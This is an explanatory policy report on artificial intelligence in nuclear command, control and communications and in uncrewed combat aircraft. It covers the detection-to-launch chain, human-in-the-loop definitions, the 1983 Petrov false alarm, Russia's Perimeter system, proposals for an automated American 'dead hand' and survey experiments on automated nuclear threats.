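# Artificial intelligence in nuclear command and in uncrewed fighter jets: risks, safeguards and state positions

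## Nuclear command, combat aircraft and the meaning of a human in the loop

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors, computers and links that detects an attack, informs a country's leaders, and carries and authenticates launch orders. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s, and several nuclear-armed states are now exploring what newer artificial intelligence (AI) could add. Air forces are also developing armed jets that fly without a pilot on board. In both fields, officials promise to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person stays involved in what the machine does. The practical meaning of this promise depends on the stage at which the person is involved and on what they can still find out or change.

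Concern about AI in nuclear forces is mainly about the systems around the warhead. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) puts the American NC3 network at more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Under the "always/never" requirement, the network must always carry out a president's launch order and never allow a launch by accident or without such an order. But if a president believes a false warning and gives a valid order, the network can start a war by mistake even when every later part works as designed.

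"AI" covers several kinds of software here. Fixed-rule automation follows rules that programmers wrote in advance, such as raising an alert when a heat reading passes a set level. Image and signal classifiers learn from examples to identify what a sensor picks up, for instance to tell a missile launcher from a lorry. A large language model (language model for short) trains on large amounts of text and can then answer questions and write. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. It suits tasks that a simulator can repeat many times.

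Missile warning has long relied on fixed rules. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that nuclear planners have preferred systems whose reasoning they can predict and verify. Systems that learn from data are harder to verify, and there have been few nuclear crises to train them on. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes this shortage as a common worry.

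### From detection to launch

The steps below follow the American chain, which has an unusually full public record. Other states' chains differ. In India, for example, only a political council can authorise nuclear use.

Long-range missiles fired at the United States from Russian territory would arrive in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service; missiles from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), ground stations process the satellite data and send it to three command centres: the joint US–Canadian aerospace defence command (NORAD) in Colorado, US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for nuclear operations, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

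The sensors also detect many things other than missiles. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted Strategic Command instruction from 2011, which newer rules may have replaced. The instruction lists aurora and solar glare among the sources of background noise. Staff can adjust the balance between catching every launch and issuing false reports, but according to the instruction they can never eliminate false reports. Commanders deliberately accept more false reports in exchange for speed when the threat is short-range missiles in a regional war, but not when it is an attack on North America. A classifier could be added at this step to separate launches from noise faster than present software does. It might improve the balance, but somebody would still have to decide how many false reports to accept.

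Assessment comes next and overlaps with detection. Warning crews judge whether the missiles threaten North America and how confident they are. They seek confirmation from radar, a practice called dual phenomenology because it uses two types of sensor that rely on different physics. Five radar sites, from Alaska to Britain, could detect intercontinental missiles about ten minutes after launch. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. In Knight-Boyle's looser account, crews report an initial level of confidence soon after the first detection, and a president under severe time pressure could order a launch before the radars had provided any information. On that account, dual phenomenology is a strong institutional habit that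 nothing physically enforces.

Software already calculates trajectories and impact points at this stage. AI could also merge many sensor feeds into one picture, tell warheads from decoys and compare the tracks with intelligence files. Saltini and colleagues expect this to reduce false alarms. But if one program merges the satellite and radar data, a fault in that program could corrupt both checks at once.

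Advisers brief the president in an emergency conference. Duty officers normally bring in more senior people step by step, but in a massive surprise attack they would probably connect the president immediately. The head of Strategic Command would explain the strike options, which planners have prepared in advance and condensed into what a former military aide likened to a "Denny's breakfast menu". Planners can also build a small new option during the crisis, with a quick legal review. The conference is the natural place for decision support, which is software that sorts information, assesses a situation or proposes options but leaves the choice to a person. Command centres already have some. A language model could summarise intelligence reports for the conference, and planning software could re-rank targets as news came in. Saltini and colleagues worked from open documents and inferred part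 of this account, because so much of the system is secret.

The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Advisers may object, but neither they nor Congress can overrule a lawful order. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Several nuclear-armed governments have pledged that humans will make this decision, so AI would mostly influence it through the warning and the options that reach the president.

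The president authenticates the order by reading a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not arm any weapons. The Pentagon command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, and can send it within a minute. Software already composes such messages once a person has made the decision. AI could help route them around damaged or jammed links.

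Launch is the quickest stage for land-based missiles, which could fire about two minutes after crews receive the order. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, who check the codes and turn keys together. Two crews are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three refuse. Submarines need about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch. The most likely use of AI in the launch stage is predicting equipment failures.

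### Why the president has so little time

The ten-minute limit comes partly from missile flight times and partly from policy. A president has to decide that fast only if launch on warning is to remain an option. Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads explode. American officials tend to call it "launch under attack", reasoning that several independent sensors would have confirmed the attack. Su and colleagues find that term misleading, since the American missiles would still leave before any detonation.

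The alternative is to wait and rely on a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that survive the first attack. Submarines hidden at sea make this possible for the United States, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. Critics of launch on warning argue that haste raises the risk of accidental war, and they cite false warnings during the Cold War, including one in the Soviet Union in 1983. Defenders reply that a president can always delay and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. They add that being able to launch either promptly or later strengthens deterrence.

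AI could give leaders more or less time to decide whether to launch. Faster processing might leave them more of their ten minutes for thinking. But AI may also make submarines and mobile launchers easier to find, and a government that doubts it could retaliate after a first strike has more reason to launch on warning. The other side's AI can therefore shorten a leader's deadline even if the leader's own network uses no AI.

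### The chain in a combat aircraft

A combat aircraft carries out a similar chain of tasks. It flies to an area, finds objects with its sensors and identifies them, and then a person or a machine chooses a target and releases a weapon. Designers can automate each of these tasks separately. A commentary in Just Security gives the example of a machine that steers itself along a route while a person picks the destination.

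Today, when an American fighter fires an AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile, the pilot chooses to attack and the missile handles the last part of the flight. As Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) describes it, the pilot finds an object on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set region of the sky, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates how to hit it.

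In an uncrewed jet, software does more of the work. Reinforcement learning might produce the software that flies the jet and manoeuvres it into a firing position, and a classifier might suggest what a radar contact is. The jet can still hold fire until a person in another aircraft or on the ground approves the shot, so a jet that flies itself does not necessarily decide whom to attack. That approval depends on a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), one attraction of weapons that select their own targets is that they could operate where communications are poor or absent.

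### In, on and out of the loop

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act against a target until a person approves. The AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, meets this definition if the pilot judges the target hostile before firing. The Pentagon adopted a similar definition in 2012, under which the weapon must require "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026).

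With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, can work this way. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, lists it with the Aegis and Patriot defence systems among weapons that can engage targets without a person firing each shot. Militaries have deployed such systems for decades.

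When a human is out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets, and nobody can approve or stop the action in time. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area, searches for enemy radars and dives on one, with no human decision after launch.

These labels depend on how the task is defined. The pilot is out of the loop if the task is the AMRAAM's final approach, but in the loop if it is the whole attack. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) finds the same problem with collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), the US Air Force's name for uncrewed jets that fly with piloted fighters and take high-level orders from them. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, described the pilot in 2022 as "calling plays". Some would put that pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, has treated a person who only gives the initial order as out of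 it. Speed also blurs the distinction, because a supervisor who has only half a second to press a stop button is only nominally on the loop.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop these terms and ask for meaningful human control instead. That phrase is also disputed, but it usually means that the person has the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. His strongest complaint is that "in the loop" sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement. The labels are still useful for separating weapons that wait for approval from weapons that do not, provided the speaker says which task the loop covers.

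In nuclear command, a president who must give the order is clearly in the loop for launch. But software has already filtered the signals used to judge whether an attack is under way, and the president sees only what remains. Final approval is a weak safeguard if the person giving it has no independent way to check the information.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it, weakens the safeguard of having a human in the loop. Su and colleagues describe how it could develop gradually, as operators come to mistake a program's suggestions for their own judgement. It can affect a pilot approving a target as easily as an officer reading a warning screen, and a tight deadline leaves less time to check the output. Reflexive distrust doesn't solve the problem, because it can lead a crew to dismiss a correct warning.

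### Where the two domains differ

Air forces make firing decisions many times in a war and can rehearse them many more times in simulators and on test ranges, so engineers can count a system's errors and compare them with a pilot's. A claim that AI makes the nuclear decision safer is much harder to test, because no leader has ever had to respond to a real nuclear missile attack. The only practice comes from exercises and past false alarms.

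A president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons usually has minutes, while a pilot in a close fight or a crew defending a ship may have seconds. This difference is the best argument for letting a machine act first in air combat. But when nuclear-armed states are neighbours, their leaders can also have only seconds. After India fired BrahMos cruise missiles in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

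Mistakes by uncrewed jets are also easier to contain than mistakes in nuclear command. A mistaken shot might kill one aircrew or, at worst, the passengers of an airliner, but a commander can then recall the other jets, ground the fleet and have the software changed. A mistaken nuclear launch could send dozens of missiles that nobody can recall, and the country under attack would probably retaliate before anyone had explained the error.

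The two domains overlap because many sensors and command posts serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attack on one of them in a conventional war can look like the start of a nuclear war. Su and colleagues report that Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian early-warning radar sites and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025.

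## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Perimeter retaliation system

The best-known Soviet false alarm began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. His screens showed data from Oko, a new Soviet satellite system designed to detect the heat of missiles leaving US silos. A siren went off, and the system reported that five missiles were on their way. According to *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026), the alert carried the system's highest level of confidence.

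The timing made an attack easier to believe. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner at the start of the month, killing 269 people, and the United States was preparing to station new missiles in Europe. Soviet leaders were also worried about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise due later that autumn. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) describes the exercise as centred on the use of tactical nuclear weapons.

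Petrov knew Oko unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting the system's programs, and he worked regular 12-hour shifts at the centre to stay familiar with it. The military had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready, and Petrov did not entirely trust it. He also found the size of the reported attack odd because he expected an American first strike to be a barrage, since five missiles would leave the Soviet Union well able to hit back.

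Petrov checked for visual confirmation of the launches, and the ground radars showed nothing. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists the radars among his reasons for judging the alarm false. In the first minutes, though, an empty radar screen was weak evidence, because the Soviet Union had no radars far forward and could detect missiles only late in their flight. Petrov later spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", as quoted by the broadcaster RFE/RL.

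Petrov reported the warning to the next command centre up and said he judged it false, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), though some retellings say he kept it to himself. Sunlight caused the false alarm. Hackaday's *The False Alarm That Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* (2021) explains that, near the autumn equinox, the sun's position and some high clouds sent reflected light into a satellite's infrared sensors. The Soviet Union later added satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator, to corroborate warnings from the first set.

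### What the alarm could have led to

Podvig's reconstruction of the Soviet procedure suggests that the Soviet Union would not have launched its missiles on warning alone. This casts doubt on the credit Petrov often gets for preventing a nuclear war. Nazir and Imtiaz call a retaliatory strike "almost certain" if he had passed the alarm on as real, but that assumes a launch on warning.

An alarm from the satellites would normally have gone through the command centres of the early-warning army and the air defence forces to the General Staff. The duty officer there would have set up a conference call between political and military leaders. If they agreed, they would have sent a "preliminary command" to enable the Soviet launch system, which in peacetime was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for proof of the attack, which normally meant nuclear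 explosions on Soviet soil. Only after that could the leaders order a launch, and they could still choose not to.

Soviet planners had considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but rejected it because their radars would have given leaders too little time and they were confident that enough missiles would survive a first strike. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the military began preparing to fire while an attack was under way, but it still planned to wait for the first explosions.

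So if Petrov had confirmed the alarm and every command centre above him had agreed, the worst result would probably have been a preliminary command. Even that would have been dangerous, because leaders who believed that missiles were coming would have brought their forces a step closer to launch in one of the tensest months of the Cold War. Podvig's evidence is limited mostly to memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are available. He also accepts that the equipment would have allowed a launch on warning if the leaders had insisted on one. The written procedure makes it unlikely that this alarm would have led to war, but frightened people with 20 minutes left might not have followed it.

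### What one officer's judgement proves

The usual lesson from 1983 is that nuclear forces need a human in the loop. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argued in War on the Rocks in 2024 that Petrov used an understanding of context that AI systems often lack. Petrov's strongest argument did rest on an idea about how a war would start, which was not in the satellite data. He also knew how his system could go wrong. An officer using a modern classifier might not, because people normally can't tell how an AI system reached its conclusion, as *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out.

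But this is one case, and Petrov was not a typical operator. An officer who had never worked on the software might have followed orders and confirmed the attack. Petrov was also lucky that the glare produced only five false launches. If it had produced two hundred, his reasoning about barrages would have pointed towards a real attack. And since every alarm of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, an officer who dismissed all of them would have been right each time but would also dismiss a real one.

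Experiments on automation bias are also discouraging. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes a study in which pilots said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence, but did so in the simulator. Afterwards, they wrongly told the researchers that there had been other evidence.

Two American false alarms make a better argument for human checks than Petrov's case does. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that in November 1979, missile crews received warning of a massive Soviet strike and strapped themselves into their chairs, ready to launch. The following June, warning displays showed two missiles, then none, then 200, and different command posts saw different numbers. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that officers convened a threat assessment conference, reviewed the raw sensor data and found no launches.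 A single computer chip had failed. The officers could rely on data that had not passed through the faulty computer and a procedure that required them to check it, so they did not need Petrov's instinct or his knowledge of the software.

### How Perimeter works, as far as anyone outside knows

Under the Soviet plan to wait for explosions before retaliating, the first warheads might kill the country's leaders and destroy the General Staff's command post, leaving nobody to give the order. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, was one of several backups for this situation. Its command missiles, instead of delivering warheads, would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to missile silos, bypassing every level of command in between. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* dates Perimeter's entry into service to 1985, two years after Petrov's alarm.

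In Podvig's account, the leaders give a preliminary command while they are still alive. It authorises a reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions hold. The post must have confirmation of nuclear explosions, and published descriptions mention seismic, light, radiation and air-pressure sensors for this. It must also establish that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone. Authority to launch then passes to people of much lower rank in a protected bunker. Field and Beudot both say the bunker holds three duty officers.

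The command missiles and the reserve post are fairly well attested, but whether the duty officers have a real choice is still disputed. The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports that Perimeter would trigger launches automatically, and *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an article reprinted by Reader Supported News, describes it similarly. Podvig has better evidence, Soviet documents showing that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would have switched on during a "threatening period" after notifying the adversary. According to these documents, the idea had too little support among the leaders, and the system never operated in that mode. Podvig adds that it is unknown how much autonomy the operators would have had.

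Perimeter therefore probably kept a human in the loop, but its officers would have had little to go on beyond dead telephone lines and sensor reports of explosions, and nobody to consult. The present state of the system is even less clear. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved, but neither statement shows how automatic it is. The Soviet version, as described in published sources, did not need AI in the modern sense, since a few fixed rules would be enough.

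Perimeter has a worse reputation than its design deserves. A false alarm caused by sunlight, like the one in 1983, could not have triggered it, because it required nuclear explosions as well as a warning. It may even have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow, whatever happens to Moscow, has less reason to fire on an unconfirmed alarm. Perimeter could have this effect even if it was secret, but it could deter an American strike on the Soviet leadership only if the United States knew about it. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States.

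### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They were concerned that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, far sooner than a long-range missile, a problem they call attack-time compression. Cruise missiles that are hard to detect could also destroy parts of the command network before the president made a decision.

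They considered three other options and found drawbacks in each. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, but many Americans would die. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they faced the same time pressure and agreed to negotiate. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, select the matching response from those the president had chosen in advance, and direct the forces. Unlike Perimeter, it would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat, without waiting for an explosion. That wait protected the Soviet design against a false warning.

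Lowther and McGiffin's second, more specific article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), proposes that a new president work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In a real emergency, the system in manual mode would show the president the planned response that best matched the situation. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would be brought in if they disagreed.

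Presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so one of them could face the decision with no practice. But manual mode already deals with that problem, and having presidents attend the exercises would too, so the case for automatic mode has to rest on deterrence.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argues that the new Russian weapons have changed little. The Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but on a long flight it is slower and so gives more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo threatens ports and coastal cities, not Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. O'Brien also expects an automated system's data to be least reliable when they matter most, because an enemy would feed the sensors false information before a war and attack the sensors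 once the war began. He prefers mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and submarines carrying sealed orders.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out to Field that a warning algorithm would have to learn from simulated attacks because training data is scarce. Lowther and McGiffin answer in their later article that the present warning network collects plenty of data for narrow tasks, such as recognising the heat of a launch. That seems right for those tasks, but the data does not help with judging what an attack means or which response fits it. Agreement between algorithms also adds little if they all use the same infrared data, since one unfamiliar kind of glare could mislead them all. Lowther and McGiffin do want to keep the cross-check between satellites and radar.

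The main disagreement is about second-strike forces. Horowitz thinks the United States can tolerate shorter warning because it will always be able to retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike means a first one has already landed. That is true, but automatic retaliation would not stop the incoming missiles either. It helps only if it deters an attack, and an enemy that cannot find American submarines should already expect retaliation. The case for automatic retaliation is stronger for a state that doubts its forces or its leaders would survive. A discussion in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* similarly concludes that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

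### Automation as a way of making threats believable

Perimeter and the American proposal are both meant to deter a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that an aggressor could use the same kind of system to keep others from interfering. They start from the premise that a nuclear threat may look like a bluff when both sides can retaliate, because carrying it out would be close to suicide.

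The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two cars drive at each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver can still turn. Political scientists call this tying one's hands. A government can do something similar by putting its missiles on high alert or giving launch authority to junior officers, but a person still has to decide to fire. An automated system removes most of that decision. People would still have to build it and switch it on, and the target would have to think they might have done so.

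In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin would make the final decision, while in the other Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

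In the first two surveys, members of the public each read one of these versions. In the third, members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

| | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
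| Willingness to cross the line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The results for MPs matter most, because MPs are closest to the people who would decide, and they fit the theory only in part. Automation made MPs less willing to fight for Estonia without making them think a nuclear strike more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters, but the survey tested neither explanation. The shift was also small. An earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, puts average opposition on a seven-point scale at 3.0 for the automated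 threat and 2.8 for the ordinary one. In that version, MPs put the chance of a strike at 34.3 percent after a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear use, so making the threat explicit did more to raise their estimate than automating it.

The wording may matter too. The first survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that statement from the later two because a real system might well include an override. The public's willingness to cross the line then no longer differed significantly between the two threats, although the MPs, who also read the softer wording, did respond differently to them.

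These results come from one scenario in one country, and answering a survey carries none of the consequences of a real decision. The scenario also removed the hardest problem in making such a threat, which is convincing the other side that the system exists and is switched on. On the other hand, respondents had strong reasons to stand firm, because Estonia is a NATO ally and Britain has its own nuclear weapons.

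The accident figures are a problem for the theory, because a threat works by making defiance look more dangerous than compliance. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived risk of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, but it raised the perceived risk of a mistaken launch by about 13 points even if NATO did not. By those figures, backing down reduced the perceived risk no more under the automated threat than under the ordinary one. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might still push a country to give way. That makes sense if giving way would end the crisis and Russia would then turn the system off.

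The public's fear of accidents was reasonable. In the scenario, Russian weapons launch when Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft, so a false detection would also trigger a launch. An officer in Petrov's position could still see that the reading was wrong, but reporting it would not stop the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, though the market recovered. A government could make its system safer by adding a way to cancel the launch, but if the other side knew about it, they could expect a sane leader to use it, and the threat would be no more believable than before.

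## Artificial intelligence in the modernisation of nuclear command

The United States is replacing much of a nuclear command network that dates from the Cold War, and engineers could build AI into the new parts. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a network in which many components began as analogue technology. Old equipment gives hackers less to attack. Digital replacements can carry more data and exchange it more easily, but they bring a risk of malware and forged signals, especially where they connect to older machines.

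The programme covers most steps between detection and launch. New infrared satellites will watch for missiles, and a ground system called FORGE will process and combine their data. The Air Force has ordered aircraft under a $13 billion contract to replace the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could command the forces if an attack destroyed the command posts on the ground. New communications satellites will need new terminals, and the Navy is upgrading the aircraft that relay orders to submarines. The head of Strategic Command has led the programme since 2018, though Hays thinks too many other organisations still control parts of it.

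FORGE is the most likely place for AI in the warning system because it combines data from many sensors, a task for which officials and analysts often propose AI. But much of the network is too old to run AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 officials and specialists, who saw the resulting delay as a chance to decide where AI belongs before anyone installs it.

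### What Strategic Command wants and what exists

Strategic Command (STRATCOM) has been open about its aims for AI but vague about the details. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* quotes General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, telling a 2024 conference that it was exploring "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for the modernisation. He expected AI to improve decisions, integrate nuclear and conventional operations more closely and speed up data-sharing with allies. He also called for research into failures that spread from one system to another. In a speech the same year, a STRATCOM official said the command was developing "human-led decision support tools" for complex situations with little time.

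Cotton went further in a written statement to the Senate in March 2025, which Hays quotes. He wrote that the command "will use" AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that new digital engineering tools could help it adopt AI in the "nuclear systems architecture". He promised that AI would stay subordinate to people. Accelerating decisions is in tension with the usual argument for AI, that it would give leaders more time. The two are consistent only if AI speeds up the staff work and the president uses the time saved to think.

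How much AI the command already uses depends on what counts as AI. Participants in the 2025 workshop said that early warning and signal processing already used AI, but their definition of AI included older, rule-based programs that combine data from several command centres. They thought the United States was probably also exploring machine learning, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, which includes language models. In September 2025, Shanahan (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its command systems. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's statement, which Shanahan quotes in part, unless Shanahan meant only the systems closest to a launch decision.

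The situation in late 2026 is similar. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report continuing work on cybersecurity for the command network. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the present warning systems as semi-automated and treats better processing and checking by AI as a future possibility. So rule-based software is in service, decision-support tools and cyber defence are in development, and, as far as the public record shows, AI that recommends nuclear options to a president is still only being discussed. Officials have published almost nothing about tests or error rates.

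The workshop also found no agreed American guidance for judging proposals to add AI, or for comparing them with solutions that don't need it. Congress had said in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, such as the checks that an order is genuine, but this general standard leaves engineers to decide what counts as weakening.

### China, Russia, Britain and France

Far less is public about the other nuclear powers. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that the use of AI in each country's military is a well-kept secret. CNAS's *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) cites China's expanding arsenal as one reason to think that the nuclear order has changed. Participants in the 2025 workshop asked whether Chinese choices should affect American ones. For most uses they probably shouldn't, since a program that helps China maintain its missiles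 gives the United States no reason to automate its own warning system. Chinese software that could find American submarines would be an exception.

Russia has the longest public record of automation, but the evidence concerns Perimeter and a few new weapons, not machine learning in its command posts. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, worry that Russia could send one of those weapons, the Poseidon nuclear torpedo, on an uncrewed patrol and then lose control of it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear weapons, suggested in the ChinaTalk discussion that Russian leaders automate because they do not trust their own people to carry out an order.

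Britain's 2022 strategy for military AI promises political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The phrase allows for AI in those systems but does not make clear whether Britain plans to use it. Britain, France and the United States issued a joint statement on human control that year, but Shanahan notes that the text never mentions AI.

### The case for AI

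McGuire thinks people misstate the American position when they summarise it as no AI in nuclear command. He wants a human to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but he also wants AI "throughout" the rest of the network, above all in warning and detection.

The strongest part of his case is the amount of data. The designers of the old network had a Soviet attack in mind. Hays points out that its successor must also follow events such as Israeli interceptions of Houthi missiles in space and exchanges of fire between India and Pakistan. More satellites and radars will help, but they will also produce more data than a warning crew can read. Software that detects faint launches sooner or rules out harmless ones faster would make those sensors more useful. Vaddi adds that people might take only a few minutes longer than a machine to combine intelligence, but a president with ten minutes cannot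 spare them. Once a war had begun, AI might also track which targets other weapons had already destroyed, so that a president did not order a needless strike.

AI may not give leaders as much extra time to decide as it seems to offer. Some participants at the 2025 workshop feared that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions and speed up the whole conflict. A president who receives a finished assessment after three minutes, for example, may come under pressure to act on it after four. Governments also have other ways to gain time, and giving up launch on warning would gain far more than any software could. The workshop's report recommends comparing AI with such alternatives before adopting it. Defenders of launch on warning would reject that alternative, and so would place more value on the time AI could save.

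AI has a firmer basis in cyber defence because intrusions into computer networks are common, so engineers have real examples to train on and can measure how often a program misses one. Attackers will also use AI, and defenders without it may respond too slowly. But a defensive program that mistook a genuine launch order for an intrusion and blocked it would violate the "always" half of the always/never requirement, so there must be limits on what such a program can shut down.

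Several other uses attract little opposition. Participants in the workshop agreed that predicting equipment faults carries little risk, and Shanahan sees clear value in AI for warhead design and safety. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how a conflict might escalate. People have days or months to check the output in all these uses, whereas a warning crew has only minutes.

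### What a warning program cannot learn from experience

Because there is no real nuclear attack to learn from, a warning program has to train on simulated ones, which rely on their designers' guesses about what the enemy would do. If those guesses are wrong, the program may score well in every test and still fail in a real attack. The shortage of data is worse for software that would plan strikes or predict an opponent's reaction. Some workshop participants wanted such software to learn only from "ground truth", meaning observed facts, but there are hardly any about how leaders behave under nuclear attack.

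A learned classifier may also put an unfamiliar input in the wrong category with high confidence, because it has to assign every reading to some category. The Soviet satellite system that alarmed Petrov's command centre used fixed rules and made a similar error, classifying reflected sunlight as missile launches. Engineers could read those rules afterwards to find the fault, but they may never find a clear reason for an error made by a large learned model.

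The wording of a program's output also matters. Depp and Scharre imagine a program trained to spot missiles taking on fuel. It could report "fueling", which is what it detected, or "preparing to launch", which is a conclusion about the enemy's intent. An officer who reads "fueling" might look for more evidence, while one who reads "preparing to launch" might assume somebody already has. They also ask whether officers should see the raw data or only the program's conclusion, and whether a person may simply pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president. American policy requires a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision, but it does not settle either question.

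Raw data would help only an officer who had time to read it and was still paying attention. Depp and Scharre doubt that people can watch a machine work correctly for hours and then catch its one error in seconds. As a military example, they cite the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Humans were in the loop both times but did not fully understand what the system was doing.

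### Why the two sensors have to fail separately

The main protection against a bad reading is dual phenomenology, the practice of checking satellites against radar. Hays connects the official guidance on it to the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The Pentagon calls for "two independent information sources using different physical principles" and says that these "help clarify" what is happening, but this wording does not forbid a decision based on one source. The term "dual phenomenology" does not appear in unclassified government documents.

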